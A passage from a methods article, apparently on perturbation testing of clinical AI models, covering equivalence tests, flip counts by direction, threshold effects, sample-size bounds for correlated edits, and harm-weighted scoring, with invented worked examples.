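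The scores varied less between prompts on the rare diseases than on the exam questions. The abstract describes this as less variable answers, a slightly different claim. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility was generally associated with accuracy. GPT-4's right and wrong diagnoses had similar scores, except under one prompt, where the right ones had higher internal repeatability. Of the three models, Llama 3.2-1B, a very small one, was the most reproducible in meaning. A device that always gave the same answer would have been more reproducible still. Similarly, in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Llama-3-8B gave the same answer in all three runs of every case, while GPT-5 did so in 95% of cases.

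The models are old, and the scores are hard to translate into clinical failures. Two long answers about one patient can share most of their content but end with different diagnoses. A model's uncertainty may also be only between two synonyms, which would lower its internal score without affecting care. A perturbation test can count failures more directly by comparing the diagnoses or recommended actions.

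### Showing that a difference is small enough

Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that a device is invariant, as the ChatGPT Health results for race showed, but researchers often assume that it does. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s, 59 of which claimed that two things were equivalent because the difference between them wasn't significant.

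An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter, and checks whether the data rule this out. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual procedure. The tester first sets a margin, such as ±0.03 for the average change in a risk estimate. One test then checks whether the data rule out a rise larger than 0.03, and another does the same for a fall. Both succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin, so the tester can check the interval instead. Drug regulators use the same method for generic medicines.

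The table applies it to invented results for the switch to "SpO2". In every row, the changes for individual patients have a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Patients | Average change | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within ±0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.01 | −0.029 to 0.049 | No | Not shown |
| 200 | +0.01 | −0.002 to 0.022 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | +0.01 | 0.006 to 0.014 | Yes | Yes |
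| 200 | +0.06 | 0.048 to 0.072 | Yes | No |

A significance test gives the same result in the first two rows, but only the second is evidence of stability. In the third row, the test is large enough to detect a change too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found this in four models, whose scores differed significantly between the two languages but by at most 4.8 percentage points, well inside the margin of 10.

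Anyone who sets the margin after seeing the data can find one that fits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its margins from its results, so it claims only to have ruled out effects of a certain size. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that psychologists with no other basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample could detect. This would be a bad rule for a clinical device, because the smallest tests would get the widest margins. Clinicians should base the margin, like the tolerances, on what matters to the patient.

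A directional relation needs only one of the two tests. Suppose the specification requires lower oxygen saturation to raise the estimate by at least 0.05 on average. If 200 patients show an average rise of 0.07, with the same standard deviation as before, the 90% interval starts at 0.058 and the device passes. An average rise of 0.055 would not be enough, because the interval would start at 0.043. The upper end of the interval matters only if the clinicians have also set a maximum.

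### Changes that cancel out

A device can pass an equivalence test on the average change in its output and still fail for most patients, because increases and decreases can cancel out. In the second row of the table, the average change is 0.01, but if the individual changes follow a bell curve, the output changed by more than 0.05 for about 62% of patients. That was the tolerance for a single patient in the earlier examples. The tester should therefore count the patients whose output changed too much and test whether their share is acceptably low.

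Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when individual answers change. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making harmless edits, replaced words in general science questions with words that people often confuse with them. About fifty answers changed in each model tested, but accuracy barely changed.

Noise alone can change a model's answers. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam* tested GPT-3.5, now an old model, on the same 335 questions several times. Between the first and second attempts, 80 answers changed, although the number correct only fell from 208 to 201. Twenty answers went from wrong to right, so 27 must have gone from right to wrong, and the other 33 from one wrong answer to another.

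Testers should report flips in each direction separately. Suppose 15 of 200 patients get a different triage level after an edit, 12 of them less urgent and three more urgent. If the edit had no effect, flips in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.5% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend this calculation, the exact McNemar test, for finding a consistent direction. The test needs only one run of each version. An eight-to-seven split would show no consistent direction, even though 15 patients would still have received a different triage level.

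### Movement below a threshold

The flip rate doesn't count a paraphrase that raises a patient's estimate from 0.12 to 0.28 if the hospital calls the emergency team at 0.30. The same paraphrase could raise another patient's estimate from 0.20 to above 0.30, and the hospital would then call the team.

Harada's study of prompt wording recorded changes in both the model's top action and its probabilities for all eight actions. With instructions meant to keep its answers stable, Gemma 3 12B switched its top action in only 2.2% of comparisons at the first stage of the cases. Its probabilities moved more than this low rate suggests, by an average distance of 0.092, which is about what results from shifting a little over ten percentage points between two equally likely options. By the third stage, the distance had roughly doubled to 0.214, and the share of switched actions had risen more than tenfold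 to 25.3%. A tester who scored only the top action at the first stage would have had little warning of this increase in switching.

Shifts too small to change the answer can also have a consistent direction. *Compared to What?* swapped the sex in biographies of nurses and professors and asked Qwen3-32B for each person's profession. Changing a man to a woman lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%. But the swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, because the model usually gave one profession such a high probability that a shift of this size didn't change its answer.

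Scoring only probabilities would miss threshold crossings such as the earlier move from 0.29 to 0.31, so a tester should record both the probabilities and the decision and check that they agree. At the last stage of Harada's cases, the action Gemma named as its first choice was the one it had given the highest probability in only about 39% of its outputs.

The tester also needs a rule for outputs that can't be scored. Harada compared two outputs only if both were in the required format, which is reasonable for measuring how far the probabilities moved. For gpt-oss 20B under the stabilising instructions, this left 489 of 1,080 comparisons. In many of the others, a hospital would have received nothing usable, so a specification should count missing outputs as failures, or at least report how many were missing.

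### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose a device satisfies an invariance relation for all 300 patients tested. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1%, a hospital that handles 20,000 patient descriptions a year would have about 200 failures.

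With no failures in n independent pairs, the upper bound is roughly 3/n:

| Pairs without a failure | True failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

These figures require independent pairs, and many edits of one patient are not independent. A description that confuses a device will probably confuse it after several different edits. If the 300 pairs come from 30 patients with ten edits each, and each patient's ten results are always the same, the tester has really run 30 tests and the bound is 9.5%. Usually the truth lies in between. For m edits per patient whose results have a correlation of ρ, the pairs are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

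- number of pairs / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With ρ at 0.5, the 300 pairs are worth about 55, and the bound is about 5%.

Large published totals also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because they reuse cases. The 166,731 edits by Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues came from 1,001 patients, about 167 edits each. Bellibatlu and colleagues made 4,320 comparisons for their main model on only 16 cases. If the comparisons had been independent, the 95% interval around 8.7% would have run from about 7.8% to 9.5%. The researchers' interval, which allows for the repeated use of each case, runs from 5.6% to 11.7%, more than three times as wide. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, cites earlier work that found a similar difference.

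The usual way to calculate such an interval is to resample whole cases, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions and their paraphrases. A program draws patients at random from the test, allowing repeats, keeps all the edits of each patient it draws, and recalculates the failure rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The method doesn't work if there were no failures, because every new sample then has a failure rate of 0. In that case, the cautious choice is the 3/n rule, where n is the number of patients.

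### A joint score

*Youden's index* summarises a diagnostic test as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perturbation test can have a similar score:

- joint score = share of invariance relations passed + share of directional relations passed − 1

Only directional relations with a minimum movement should count, since a constant device passes the weaker kind.

| Device | Invariance passed | Directional passed | Joint score |
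|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the whole specification | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Changes after every edit, always in the required direction if there is one | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Returns a random number between 0 and 1 | 10% | 45% | −0.45 |

The last row assumes a tolerance of 0.05 and a minimum rise of 0.05. A device with random outputs scores 0 on Youden's index but less than 0 here, because its output must also change in the right direction.

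If every source case has one edit of each kind, the joint score is also a lower bound on the share of cases where the device passed both edits. A device that passes 80% of each kind has a joint score of 0.6, so it passed both edits on at least 60% of the cases. The true share could be as high as 80%, if both kinds of failure occurred on the same cases. Testers can count this share directly and should report it too.

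### Weighting failures by harm

The joint score treats a lost percentage point as equally bad whether the output should have stayed the same or changed, so two devices with the same score can do very different amounts of harm. On a hypothetical ward, 900 of every 1,000 updates to the notes only reword what was there, and 100 report a real deterioration. If a device wrongly changes its output after a rewording, it sends a doctor to the bedside unnecessarily.

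| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance relations passed | 99% | 65% |
| Directional relations passed | 61% | 95% |
| Joint score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Needless calls | 9 | 315 |
| Missed deteriorations | 39 | 5 |
| Total harm if a miss is as bad as 5 needless calls | 204 | 340 |
| Total harm if a miss is as bad as 50 needless calls | 1,959 | 565 |

Device A is the better choice if a missed deterioration is less than nine times as bad as a needless call, and device B is better if it is more than nine times as bad. Nobody can make this choice from the joint score, so testers should always report the two pass rates separately. The comparison also depends on how often each kind of update occurs on the ward, and test sets seldom match those proportions.

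Failures of the same kind also differ in harm. In the embolism specification, a device that does not respond to a swollen, painful calf may leave a clot untreated, while one that does not respond to a small rise in pulse will usually do less harm. The clinicians should turn the harm column into weights before the run, for the same reason they fix the tolerances in advance.

In any weighted total, good results on minor relations can still make up for a bad result on a serious one. For a relation whose failure could kill a patient, the specification can set a separate limit that the device must meet whatever its total, such as no failures in 300 different patients.
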